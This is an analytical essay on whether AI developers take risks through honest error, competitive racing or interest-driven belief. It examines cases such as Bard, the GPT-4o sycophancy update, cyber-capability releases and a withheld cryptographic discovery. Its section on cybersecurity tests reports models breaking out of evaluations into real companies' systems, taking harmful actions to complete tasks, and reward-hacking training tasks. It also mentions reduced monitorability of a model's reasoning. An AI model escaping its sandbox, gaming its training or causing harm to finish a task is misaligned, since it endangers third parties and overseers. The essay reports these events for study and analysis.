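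But sharing a danger doesn't make a developer count all of it. Drivers, for example, pollute the air even though they breathe it too. In the earlier example of five developers, a step that causes a loss of 20 for the developer who takes it causes a total loss of 100 for the five, and a further loss for everyone outside the industry. The owners' shares in the company add little to this argument, because the owners couldn't use the money if they were dead. The shares matter more in a smaller disaster that bankrupts the company but leaves its owners alive.

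Barnett's point about shared benefits is stronger. In Tan's model, a developer that would receive nearly as much by coming second has little reason to hurry, so the incentive to race depends largely on how much the winner keeps.

### The case for seeing the risk and taking it

Shulman thought the winner could keep a great deal, since a company whose models were a few months behind might lose money on sales while its competitors earned 50% margins. Some leaders also feared what a rival would do with very powerful AI. A disaster would kill them whether they or a rival caused it, so they might accept a little more risk for a better chance of winning, as in the ratchet described earlier. Shulman added that the least worried developers would raise the danger without making this calculation, so his account allows for honest error too.

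*Making Sense of the Death Race* describes a similar calculation by a single employee. A researcher at OpenAI might expect superintelligence to kill everyone, but also expect the same outcome if they resigned. Staying brings a six- or seven-figure salary and perhaps some power if things go well.

Sharpe offered a simpler example. Two people agree that pressing a button has a 10% chance of killing them both. If they survive, whoever pressed it receives $1 million, and the next press is ten percentage points more dangerous. Someone who expects the other to press will face the first 10% risk anyway, so they might as well press first and collect the money. So both have a reason to race even though they agree on the facts.

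Barnett replied that Musk, Shulman's main example, was unusual. He thought most senior executives, such as Sundar Pichai of Google and Satya Nadella of Microsoft, wanted profits and market share, which would not justify a much higher chance of catastrophe. But Shulman's example of the company with negative margins is about ordinary profit, since an executive with no wish to rule the world may still take risks to avoid bankruptcy.

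By the end, Shulman and Barnett disagreed less than it had first seemed. Shulman put the chance of a disastrous outcome at 10% or more, yet he did not want a permanent ban and doubted that most AI companies would want one. He expected that without competition, leaders who believed they were close to very powerful AI would take an extra year or two for safety work. Barnett accepted that competition speeds up development and may lead laboratories to take more risk. He disputed only that the resulting pace was much faster than what is best for society. He argued that export controls, tariffs and regulation push the other way, because politicians get the credit for slowing AI while everyone shares the losses.

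Developers could be racing for private gain and still be going at roughly the right speed if other forces slowed them enough, so this last disagreement is not really about motives.

In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (2026), Barnett later gave some idea of how he would judge the right speed. He wrote that a one-year delay would be worthwhile if it cut extinction risk by ten percentage points, but a ten-year delay that cut it by one point would not, because nearly a billion people might die whom faster medical progress could have saved. Counting only the eight billion people alive today, a ten-year delay would break even if it cut the risk by about 12 points, or a little over one point per year.

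Barnett thinks the risk is very low and that delay would hardly reduce it, since technologies mostly become safer through use. Someone with these beliefs doesn't need a private motive to go fast. But these beliefs cannot explain Amodei's conduct, because he thinks the risk is serious and that a short delay could greatly reduce it. If extinction makes up much of the 25% risk Amodei has estimated, Barnett's own exchange rate between delay and risk would favour a two-year delay that cut the risk by three percentage points.

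### Racing by mistake

Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, thinks people may race because they misunderstand their own interests. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), she argued that people who fear a dangerous machine should consider preventing anyone from building it, rather than only trying to build a safer one first. In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), she wrote that going fast is not clearly good "even selfishly". Companies may be racing hard, but that doesn't show they are in a contest worth winning.

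In an earlier article for Time, Grace explained how an AI race differs from a classic arms race, in which one side can at least win. With AI, "the winner may be advanced AI itself". Whether it is worth hurrying depends on how much a slower pace improves safety, how bad it is to come second, and how others respond. A leader could be right that AI is dangerous but wrong about any of these.

Grace and Barnett both emphasise beliefs, but only Grace thinks that mistaken beliefs are making development too fast. Her explanation fits Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's argument that racing serves nobody. The mistake may still not be honest, because the belief that one has to race is convenient for anyone who wants to build AI anyway.

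Grace also doubts that the race is so hard to stop. In *An easy coordination problem?* (2026), she observed that four of the people who seem to be giving in to the race also say AI poses a huge and imminent risk. If so few people need to agree and they haven't, some of them may not want an agreement, or they may not have tried very hard to reach one.

### When interests shape beliefs

Sharpe accepted part of Barnett's criticism and suggested motivated reasoning as another explanation. Developers have strong reasons not to think too hard about a danger that is uncertain, possibly distant and shared by everyone. Barnett answered that people who want to slow AI also have motives to overlook its benefits, and he saw no reason to assume one side was more biased.

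Bias can affect both AI developers' employees and the developers' critics. But the unilateralist's curse depends on the people who can act alone, and the employees have the models, along with salaries and shares that could bias them. Biased critics can do similar damage only if they can block a good step.

Barnett conceded that the people pushing hardest are probably those who worry least, and that this could produce the unilateralist's curse. He thought the most worried people could cause the opposite problem by delaying everyone. His concession matters because he had earlier treated disagreement over facts as an alternative to the curse, when in the theory such disagreement is what causes it.

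### Four questions that could separate the explanations

The table shows how a developer would probably behave under each explanation.

| Question | It honestly thinks the step is safe | It sees the danger and races | Its interests shape its belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would it act if it had no rivals? | Yes | No, or only later | Perhaps not, because it would have less reason to believe the step was safe |
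| Would it stop if convinced of the danger? | Yes | Only if its rivals stopped too | Yes, but it would be hard to convince |
| Does it support limits that bind everyone? | No, because it thinks they are unnecessary | Yes, if it trusts others to comply | In general, but less so when a limit would soon affect it |
| Do its private choices match its public estimates? | Yes | Not if it plays down the danger in public | Yes |

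Researchers can't observe a frontier developer without rivals, but they can compare periods when its rivals were further behind with periods when they were closer. OpenAI reportedly cut testing time after GPT-4, which fits Shulman's prediction that developers would take more time if they could, although better and more automated tests may explain part of the cut.

To find out whether a developer would stop, someone has to ask it in advance what evidence would be enough. Otherwise the developer can always say that the evidence has not convinced it. Barnett's exchange rate between delay and risk is one answer to that question. If a developer sets a threshold, reaches it and then moves it without new evidence, honest error becomes a less likely explanation.

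Refusing to pause unilaterally is weak evidence of whether a developer is honestly mistaken or swayed by incentives, because people could sincerely disagree about what such a pause would do. Shulman supported an agreement between governments but opposed a pause by the United States alone, arguing that a smaller lead over China would leave less time for safety work when it mattered most. Another commenter, Larks, replied that China might respond by pausing too, or might slow down because it had been copying the leader.

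### What mortgage managers did with their own homes

Economists have used private choices to study a similar dispute about the 2008 financial crisis. Many people suspected that Wall Street had known house prices would collapse and had sold risky mortgage securities anyway. Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014) tested this in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* by looking at what people in the mortgage securities business did with their own homes. Someone who foresaw a crash had good reason to protect their own money, whatever their job rewarded them for.

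Cheng and colleagues sampled mid-level managers from the attendee list of the industry's largest conference in 2006. These managers bought and sold securities made from bundles of mortgages. The researchers used public records to trace the managers' home purchases and sales, and compared them with those of two groups unlikely to have inside knowledge. One group was analysts who followed large companies but not housebuilders, and the other was lawyers who did not specialise in property.

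Managers who foresaw the crash should have sold homes before prices fell in 2007. Those who suspected trouble should at least have avoided buying more property between 2004 and 2006. They did neither, and on the whole they increased their exposure, especially by buying second homes and moving to more expensive ones. The difference between the managers and the comparison groups was larger in Southern California, where the bubble was bigger, than around New York. The managers' homes were also significantly worse investments than those of the comparison groups.

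The analysts worked for similar firms and had probably also received large bonuses, so extra income is unlikely to explain the whole difference between them and the managers. Cheng and colleagues could not see all the managers' finances, and some managers may have protected themselves by betting against housing stocks. The study also provides little evidence about what the managers thought of loans to risky borrowers. In emails that emerged in lawsuits, some people in the business called particular mortgage securities garbage, but a person could know that a product was bad and still expect house prices to keep rising.

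The study is good evidence that most of these managers were not knowingly riding a bubble. But it cannot show that their mistake was honest in the sense used here, because people who profit from a boom may come to believe in it. Cheng and colleagues suggested that beliefs and incentives can reinforce each other, since lenders with little reason to check borrowers would check even less if they expected house prices never to fall.

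The same method works less well for AI. Suppose an employee owns a share worth 100, and there is a 20% chance of a disaster that would make it worthless. If the disaster would only bankrupt the company, the share is worth 80 on average, and the employee should sell it for 100. If the disaster would kill everyone, selling offers no protection, because cash would be useless too. Employees' share sales could therefore reveal fears of lawsuits or a forced shutdown, but not fears of extinction.

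Resignations are more informative. Coxon gave up his future Anthropic shares when he left, which suggests he meant what he said about safety. His resignation does not show what the people who stayed believe.

### Whether developers want everyone to slow down

Barnett argued that if laboratories wanted everyone to slow down but couldn't slow down alone, they would lobby for limits on everyone while continuing to go as fast as they could. In May 2025 he knew of no such lobbying, and he took this as a sign that they did not want much slower progress.

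Musk was arguably already an exception. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and he founded xAI that same month. His signature fits the prediction, but a pause would also have helped a new company catch up.

The evidence since then has mostly gone against Barnett. In early 2026, Semafor reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation. That summer, according to Benzinga's *Elon Musk Just Agreed With Google*, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis proposed a framework for governing frontier models. Musk and Nadella endorsed it, though Nadella was one of Barnett's examples of a conventional executive.

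In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei wrote that "we must slow the pace" at which AI models become more capable, and warned that commercial incentives could cause a race to the bottom. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposed principles for legislation and described steps Anthropic had already taken voluntarily.

OpenAI made its own proposal on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*, which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman signed. It called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that the limits could loosen as safety techniques and human abilities improved, and that laboratories would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each limit. Altman and Brockman wrote that they "would rather never build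 superintelligence" than give up humanity's control over its future.

Barnett said he would expect statements like these if developers felt trapped. But their timing is also consistent with his own explanation. Amodei wrote that he became convinced only over the previous few months, partly because AI had been advancing so fast since about the summer. Perhaps developers thought the pace was acceptable in 2025, so they did not call for slower progress, and they changed their minds when the facts changed.

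A changed estimate of the danger would explain why Amodei and Altman now want to go slower, but not why they want an agreement. If that were their only reason, they could slow down at once without one. By asking for limits on everyone, they imply that what their rivals do matters to them.

### Who gains from a limit

Developers may also support a common limit out of self-interest. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, granted that Amodei's concern might be genuine but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. He questioned whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. An agreement to slow down could also save all developers money, since each advance costs them billions.

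A developer that is ahead should prefer a limit on the pace of progress, while one that is behind should prefer a ceiling on capability. Suppose the leader's best model scores 155 on a capability index, its rival's scores 150, and each gains one point a month. If both agree to go at half speed, the leader stays five points ahead, and the rival needs ten months instead of five to reach 155. If both agree to stop at 160, the leader reaches the ceiling after five months and has to wait there, and the rival draws level five months later.

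The proposals roughly match this pattern. Anthropic, which was ahead, wanted to slow the pace, while OpenAI, which was behind, wanted limits that developers would have to earn the right to cross. The match may be a coincidence, since both ideas are reasonable ways to gain time for safety work. Karpf also reported that Altman and Musk, whose companies were behind, responded favourably to Amodei's plan, which is some evidence of sincerity.

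A limit also needs a measure, and OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about which to use. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki suggested basing common limits partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcoming the idea of shared measures but arguing that loss has three drawbacks as a basis for limits.

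A limit based on loss does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers train models to solve problems and write code. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives Kaplan's figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's overall measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but also a lower score, 137 compared with 149, so the limit would have stopped the less capable model first.

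Kaplan also thought that developers could easily make the loss look worse without weakening the model. He expected that a limit on only the first stage of training would lead them to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considered more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. According to 凤凰网科技, he supported this with evidence that flaws in Anthropic's own training environments had contributed to recent incidents. He wanted to track a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

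These objections are serious, especially the one about cheating. A limit can't reassure developers about one another if anyone can evade it without giving anything up. But disputes over details can also delay an agreement indefinitely, so whether the two companies settle on a measure will be better evidence of their motives than whether each can find fault with the other's proposal.

### Words and costly actions

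A company gives up very little by supporting a limit in an essay, so its support is weak evidence that it wants one. Suppose half of all developers want a common limit, and 90% of them say so, but so do 70% of the developers who don't want one. Hearing a developer say it wants a limit raises the chance that it is sincere only from 50% to 56%. If 40% of the sincere developers and 5% of the others would give up a lot to bring the limit about, seeing a developer do so raises the chance from 50% to 89%.

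OpenAI's call for limits on superintelligence is mainly the kind of statement a developer can make without giving up much. Its promise concerns systems it has not yet built, and OpenAI wrote in the same document that it was "imperative to continue building smarter AI" and that competition drives progress.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a post on the blog thezvi, quotes Pachocki as writing that OpenAI's published loss figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but that shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify this. Kaplan responded by publishing Anthropic's figures. Each company gave up a little secrecy, although neither had to delay a product.

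Lobbying over actual bills is a harder test, because a law can bind the company that supports it. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had long argued for regulation, even when critics accused it of trying to capture the regulators. The industry's record is mixed. In 2024 California considered SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to adopt safety plans. OpenAI opposed it and said such rules should be federal. Anthropic asked for changes and then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Musk supported the bill, but the governor vetoed it.

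In 2025 Brockman helped fund Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million that opposes strict state laws on AI and favours a single national standard. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports stronger safeguards. Brockman's support for Leading the Future seems to conflict with the proposal he signed in November 2026, although someone can consistently oppose state laws and want limits agreed across the industry. He may also have changed his mind.

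None of this lobbying was about slowing AI down. SB 1047 dealt with safety precautions, and a developer could support or oppose such a law regardless of the pace it preferred. The record therefore shows that Anthropic has given something up for its stated views on regulation, but not that any company would accept a slower pace if a law required one.

A developer could make its support for limits more convincing by promising to observe a specific limit as soon as named rivals did the same, and by letting outsiders check. A company that really felt trapped by competition would have little reason to refuse, because it would not have to fall behind alone. The promise might even benefit the company, since firms in a model described by the University of Chicago can sometimes gain from credible commitments to slower, safer development.

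## Risky moves and acts of restraint, examined one by one

Seven decisions that AI developers made between 2023 and 2026 give some idea of how well each explanation fits real events. They cannot show how often each explanation is right, because the public mostly hears about decisions that went badly or that a company wanted to announce. But for these seven, there is usually some evidence of what the developer knew, who objected, what rivals were doing and how the developer justified its choice.

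### Google releases Bard

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Microsoft soon put a similar chatbot into its search engine, Bing. People began to ask whether Google was lagging behind (SiliconANGLE, 2023). Google introduced its own chatbot, Bard, in March 2023.

In February, a Google employee wrote in an internal group that Bard was "worse than useless" and urged the company not to launch it. About 7,000 employees viewed the message and many agreed, according to InsideHook's *Google Employees Called AI Chatbot Bard a “Pathological Liar”*. Shortly before the launch, Google asked staff to test Bard. One called it "a pathological liar", and another wrote that its advice on landing a plane would regularly lead to a crash. These accounts come from a Bloomberg investigation, which Insurance Journal republished as *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023).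 Eighteen current and former workers told Bloomberg that Google was giving less priority to its ethical commitments to keep up.

People who talk to reporters about their employer are probably among its harsher critics. Others at Google thought the safety checks had worked well and that Bard was safer than other chatbots. The head of Bard told employees that it was "a collaborative A.I. service" and "not search", as Mollman reported in *Google's head of ChatGPT rival Bard reassures employees* (2023). False answers would matter less if people used Bard only to play with ideas, but someone who asked it about scuba diving might not have known it wasn't meant for search.

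After so many warnings, Google's managers must have known that Bard made things up. They could still have honestly believed that one more unreliable chatbot would do little extra harm, and they may have been right. But the timing of Bard's release is hard to explain without ChatGPT, so incentives account for it better than that belief does.

The unilateralist's curse explains little about Google's decision. OpenAI and Microsoft had already ensured that the public would get such chatbots, so that outcome did not depend on Google's estimate of their value. Google was more like the four developers in the earlier example who copy a step they would not have taken first.

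### OpenAI's flattering update

In April 2025 OpenAI released a GPT-4o update in ChatGPT that flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains with unusual frankness how this happened.

OpenAI had made several changes to the training that each looked useful individually. One rewarded the model for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up. In its early assessment, OpenAI said the combined changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

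Before the launch, the model did well in most automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, although none specifically reported flattery. OpenAI had discussed the risk of flattery for some time but had no pre-launch test for it, so it had to weigh the good results against a few testers' unease. It launched the model because of the good results, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

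The update reached all users on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and on Monday it began withdrawing the update, which took about a day. At the time, ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

The user trial measured whether people liked the model, and people tend to like flattery, so the model's flattery probably improved the result. A larger trial of the same kind would have made OpenAI more confident in a bad update. In the formula's terms, the evidence had an optimism bias, even if the people reading it were unbiased.

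This looks mostly like honest error. OpenAI reversed the update soon after the evidence changed, as a developer would if it had sincerely believed its model was safe. However, reversing an unpopular update does a company little harm. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in pleasing users, which may have made it too ready to treat their approval as a sign of quality. The only detailed account is OpenAI's own, and a company would rather admit to a gap in its tests than to having rushed.

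OpenAI does not mention competitors in that account. The Financial Times reported the same month that the company had cut its testing time. Running the same tests for longer would not have revealed a fault that none of them measured, but more time might have helped the uneasy testers work out what was bothering them.

Only OpenAI could update ChatGPT, so the number of developers able to act made no difference. Afterwards the company promised that problems with a model's behaviour could block a launch even when user trials look good. This is a higher standard than before, and OpenAI adopted it while competing with other developers.

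### Tests that reached real companies

Developers measure how well their models could carry out cyberattacks by having them look for hidden information in a simulated network, often with the usual safeguards turned off. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped from such a test through a previously unknown software flaw and then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI said it had left its deployment safeguards off to test the models' cyber abilities.

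Anthropic started checking its own tests two days later. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained access to real organisations' systems, as it reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The models did not have to escape, because the tests had an internet connection by mistake. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the outside company that provided the tests, had known about it. The two organisations that Anthropic could reach at first had not noticed the intrusions either.

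Other companies soon reported similar cases. On 4 August OpenAI (2026) described a second incident, in one of Irregular's tests. Meta confirmed an incident the next day. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) contrasted the configuration errors at Meta and Anthropic with the Hugging Face case, where the model found its own way out. On 18 September Google confirmed that its Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies in May. According to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026), Irregular said that a fictional company in its tests happened to share its name with a real internet domain, and that some tests were accidentally online.

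The four companies used the same contractor, whose error affected them all, so this should not count as four separate pieces of evidence that AI developers are reckless. All four mistakenly believed the tests were sealed when they went ahead, so none fits the unilateralist's curse, in which the most optimistic developer acts while the others hold back.

Each company could still have checked for itself. Anthropic admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on the test environment's settings as its only defence. It had watched some high-risk tests as they ran, but had generally reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards. In August it found a fourth incident, which dated from January. In a letter to Meta's chief executive, the US senator Lisa Blunt Rochester (2026) questioned how the company authorised tests with reduced safeguards. The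 developers did have a good reason to run such tests, which was to learn what a model could do before releasing it.

This kind of failure can happen without commercial pressure. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in its own tests that July, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access but had not told them exactly how they were allowed to use it.

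Competition may have played a part earlier, when the companies trained the models. Anthropic wrote that by the spring of 2026 it was producing training tasks faster than it could check them. Some of these tasks rewarded a model for cheating or were impossible to complete honestly. Anthropic suspected that such flaws contributed to the incidents. To test this, it trained a model on 80 sets of tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment and attacked outside systems. None of the released models that Anthropic tested behaved as badly.

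Anthropic did not say rivals were the reason it had produced tasks so quickly. In April it had stopped all changes to its training tasks for about a month, found problems in more than 10% of the tasks, and moved roughly 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. A company that cared only about speed would not have done this. But if competition led Anthropic to work so fast that these repairs became necessary, it could have been both racing and trying to limit the damage.

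### What the companies said afterwards

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In September, after a more thorough analysis, it changed its mind and concluded that the models had tended to dismiss evidence that they were on the real internet and had been too willing to cause harm to complete a task. In a simulated version of the worst incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

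The first explanation had been more flattering to Anthropic. The company said it had relied too much on the models' statements about what they believed, partly because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. It corrected a convenient conclusion in public, which suggests that the original mistake was honest. It also arranged for METR to investigate independently, with access to employees and a wide range of records.

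Google said that Gemini had stopped whenever it determined that it had entered a real company's systems, and that this was not misalignment. Google may be right about its own model, but Anthropic first gave a similar account, which closer study undermined.

Google was also slower to tell the public. Senjo (2026), in *Google Gemini hacked three companies in first known AI 'breakout'*, reported that Irregular had told Google about the breaches in late July. Google made sure the three companies knew, but it disclosed the breaches publicly only after The Wall Street Journal asked. It argued that the incidents had done no damage and compared them to a bug bounty, a scheme in which companies pay outsiders to find security flaws.

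Until then, Google had been one of the few AI labs without a publicly known lapse of this kind, as Sabin noted in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026). Keeping quiet preserved that advantage for about seven weeks. Google's incentives explain the silence well, although the company may have sincerely believed the incidents were too minor to announce.

Other disclosures were not entirely voluntary. The news site The Information broke the story of Meta's incident before Meta confirmed it. Osmonbekov reported in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit* (2026) that the confirmation came just after Meta launched its first coding agent. According to Willison (2026), outside researchers later reported that OpenAI's agents had attacked RubyGems, a software distribution service, in May and that OpenAI had not disclosed the attack.

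Even so, the summer's events show the value of sharing bad news. Anthropic looked for its own failures because OpenAI had published one, and found the first three within two days of starting.

### Anthropic restricts Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking for general release. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations through Project Glasswing, including technology companies such as Google and Microsoft and others such as the bank JPMorgan Chase. They could use the model to find and repair weaknesses before attackers had a similar one.

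Anthropic gave up revenue by restricting Mythos, which is better evidence of concern than a statement alone. The restriction was also good publicity for a powerful product. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws, but that its practical advantage at finding them was unclear. Anthropic was therefore right about at least part of the danger.

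The defenders' head start was short. By 1 May, Britain's AI Security Institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5. According to ypyl (2026), in *AISI Evaluates OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Cyber Capabilities*, the model succeeded at 71.4% of the institute's expert-level cyber tasks, more than Mythos Preview. It also completed a simulated attack on a company network in two of ten attempts. O'Brien (2026), in *Alphabet's Google disrupts AI hackers exploiting unknown digital flaw*, wrote that OpenAI had introduced a model similar to Anthropic's. OpenAI reserved a specialised cybersecurity version for people who defend critical infrastructure.

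On 9 June Anthropic released for general use Claude Fable 5, a model in the same class as Mythos Preview. Its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model.

On this timeline, the less cautious developer partly influenced the pace. Anthropic could decide how long to withhold its own model, but it could not stop OpenAI from offering similar abilities. This fits the unilateralist's curse if OpenAI honestly thought the danger was smaller than Anthropic did. If OpenAI agreed about the danger but did not want to fall behind, competitive incentives are the better explanation. OpenAI may also have thought that its safeguards made a wider release acceptable.

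Anthropic may have released Fable 5 in June because a rival already offered similar abilities, so withholding the model protected fewer people and lost Anthropic more customers. Or it may have done so because it had finished the safeguards, in which case it might have released the model on the same day without any rival. Its plans from before OpenAI's release would help to show which reason was right. If it had meant to wait until the autumn, for example, competition would probably explain the change.

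Other developers also adopted some of Anthropic's caution. OpenAI offered its specialised version only to selected defenders. In July Google initially limited its Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber model to governments and trusted partners, according to TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026). The companies seem to have settled on a compromise, restricting specialised hacking tools but selling safeguarded general models with similar skills. This is more careful than releasing everything, but public safety then depends on how well the safeguards work.

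The government gave little certainty in the meantime. Fortune reported that the US Commerce Department had announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their most powerful models before release. The announcement later disappeared from the department's website.

### OpenAI releases models it rates Critical

OpenAI knew more about the danger of GPT-6 Astra than Google seems to have known about the danger of Bard. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level of cyber ability. It confirmed on 1 September that Astra had reached that level, and released the model two days later.

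Astra's system card, a report on the model's abilities and risks, describes it as OpenAI's first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity and gives the grounds for that rating (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

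OpenAI argued that it could still release Astra because it had greatly strengthened its protections. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) lists stricter isolation, encryption of the saved model and monitoring among them. Ordinary users could get help with defensive work, such as checking code for weaknesses, but not with creating attacks, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. OpenAI planned to open the advanced abilities to a group of testers first, and then to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

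OpenAI's rivals were close behind, though Patience (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, reported that Astra beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in most of the comparisons that OpenAI published. He also noted that the system card recorded a real decline in how easily people could monitor the model's reasoning for signs of misalignment. OpenAI therefore disclosed a weakness in one of the methods that it and others use to keep such models under control.

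OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra followed in mid-November with the same Critical rating. Anthropic had introduced Claude Fable 5.2 about a week earlier, and the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second to it. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that both Astra models took over its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, at a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The institute had turned off the safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start.

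The institute considered its results consistent with OpenAI's rating, so OpenAI does not seem to have played down what its models can do. The results don't show whether the safeguards are good enough, and OpenAI's decision depended on that judgment.

That judgment is difficult because a small failure rate matters when a model has many users. Suppose that 500 million people use a model each week, and one in 100,000 of them tries to use it for a serious attack. If the safeguards stop 99% of these 5,000 people, 50 will get through each week. If they stop 99.9%, five will. A few hundred test attempts are not enough to tell these two failure rates apart reliably.

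OpenAI may have made an honest mistake, but only about the safeguards. Competitive incentives are also a plausible explanation, because OpenAI released a model it knew would be dangerous without safeguards while competitors were launching similar products. The release came 27 days after the first public warning, and it is unknown whether OpenAI would have taken longer without rivals. To judge whether it took a risk it recognised as too high, outsiders would need its internal estimates of how often the safeguards fail.

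### Moonshot removes some hacking skill

The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reported that the Chinese company removed cyberattack material from the model's training data to limit misuse. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Moonshot's decision is at odds with the argument that competition lowers standards, which implies that a company trying to catch up will keep every ability it can.

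A lower score is a disadvantage for a company that competes on what its models can do. The disadvantage was small, though, because Moonshot gave up only about a sixth of the possible improvement over its previous model's 33%, and many customers have no use for a model that is good at attacks. The company may also have wanted to reassure foreign customers and governments.

Moonshot then published the weights on 4 November, so other people may be able to restore some of what it removed. The company took more care than it had to over what the model learned, but it was less careful than Anthropic or OpenAI about who could have it. Whether the release did more harm than good depends on how defenders and attackers use the model, which nobody could know within a month.

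### Two companies keep a discovery secret

On 5 December 2026, the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* revealed that the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the methods that protect information on the internet. They told the US government first, did not name the affected algorithms and kept their methods secret. They said there was no immediate threat to the public and that the weaknesses did not affect newer American standards designed to withstand quantum computers.

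Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and concerned algorithms in current use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

The curse should be strongest for steps like publishing a method, which many people can take and nobody can reverse. The first to publish would also have won great scientific prestige. Both companies passed up that chance and issued their warning together instead of competing to make it. This is close to what Bostrom and colleagues recommended, because the companies left part of the decision to a shared procedure rather than each acting on its own estimate.

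But publishing would have brought neither company much revenue, and both depend on the cryptography they could have undermined. Both brought their own switch to the newer standards forward to the first half of 2027. Their restraint is good evidence that rivals can cooperate when the danger is obvious and they lose little by keeping the secret, but weaker evidence that they would delay a profitable model.

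Their restraint also does not bind anyone else. Two separate discoveries at about the same time suggest that other developers with similar models could find the method too. If five developers did, and each independently had a 90% chance of keeping it secret, the chance that all five would keep it secret is only 59%. The announcement may encourage others to look for the method, even though it does not reveal where to look. The companies presumably thought that giving people time to change their systems was worth that risk.

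### The cases compared

The table shows how well each explanation fits the seven cases and what the public evidence leaves undecided.

| Case | Honest error | Incentives | Unilateralist's curse | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google releases Bard, 2023 | Possible, about how much harm known faults would do | Best fit for the timing | Poor fit, since Google followed others | Whether the release did net harm |
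| OpenAI's GPT-4o update, 2025 | Best fit | Possible, through reliance on users' approval | Does not apply, since only OpenAI could act | Whether competition shortened the testing |
| Cybersecurity tests, 2026 | Best fit for the accidental internet access | Possible for weak checks, and likely for Google's silence | Poor fit, since the developers shared an error | Whether hurried training made the models more dangerous |
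| Anthropic restricts Mythos Preview, then releases Fable 5, 2026 | Possible, if OpenAI or Anthropic underestimated the danger | Possible for both companies' releases | Partial fit, since OpenAI's release shortened the head start | Whether Anthropic would have waited longer without rivals |
| OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, 2026 | Possible about the safeguards, but not about the models' abilities | Possible | Possible, if other developers would have held back | Whether the safeguards are good enough, and whether rivals hurried the releases |
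| Moonshot limits Kimi K3.1 Pro, 2026 | Possible, about the danger that remained | Mixed, since it gave up some ability but still published the weights | Possible for the release of the weights | Whether the release did net harm |
| Anthropic and OpenAI withhold their cryptographic methods, 2026 | No sign of one | Little to gain from publishing | Avoided so far | Whether someone else will find and publish the methods |
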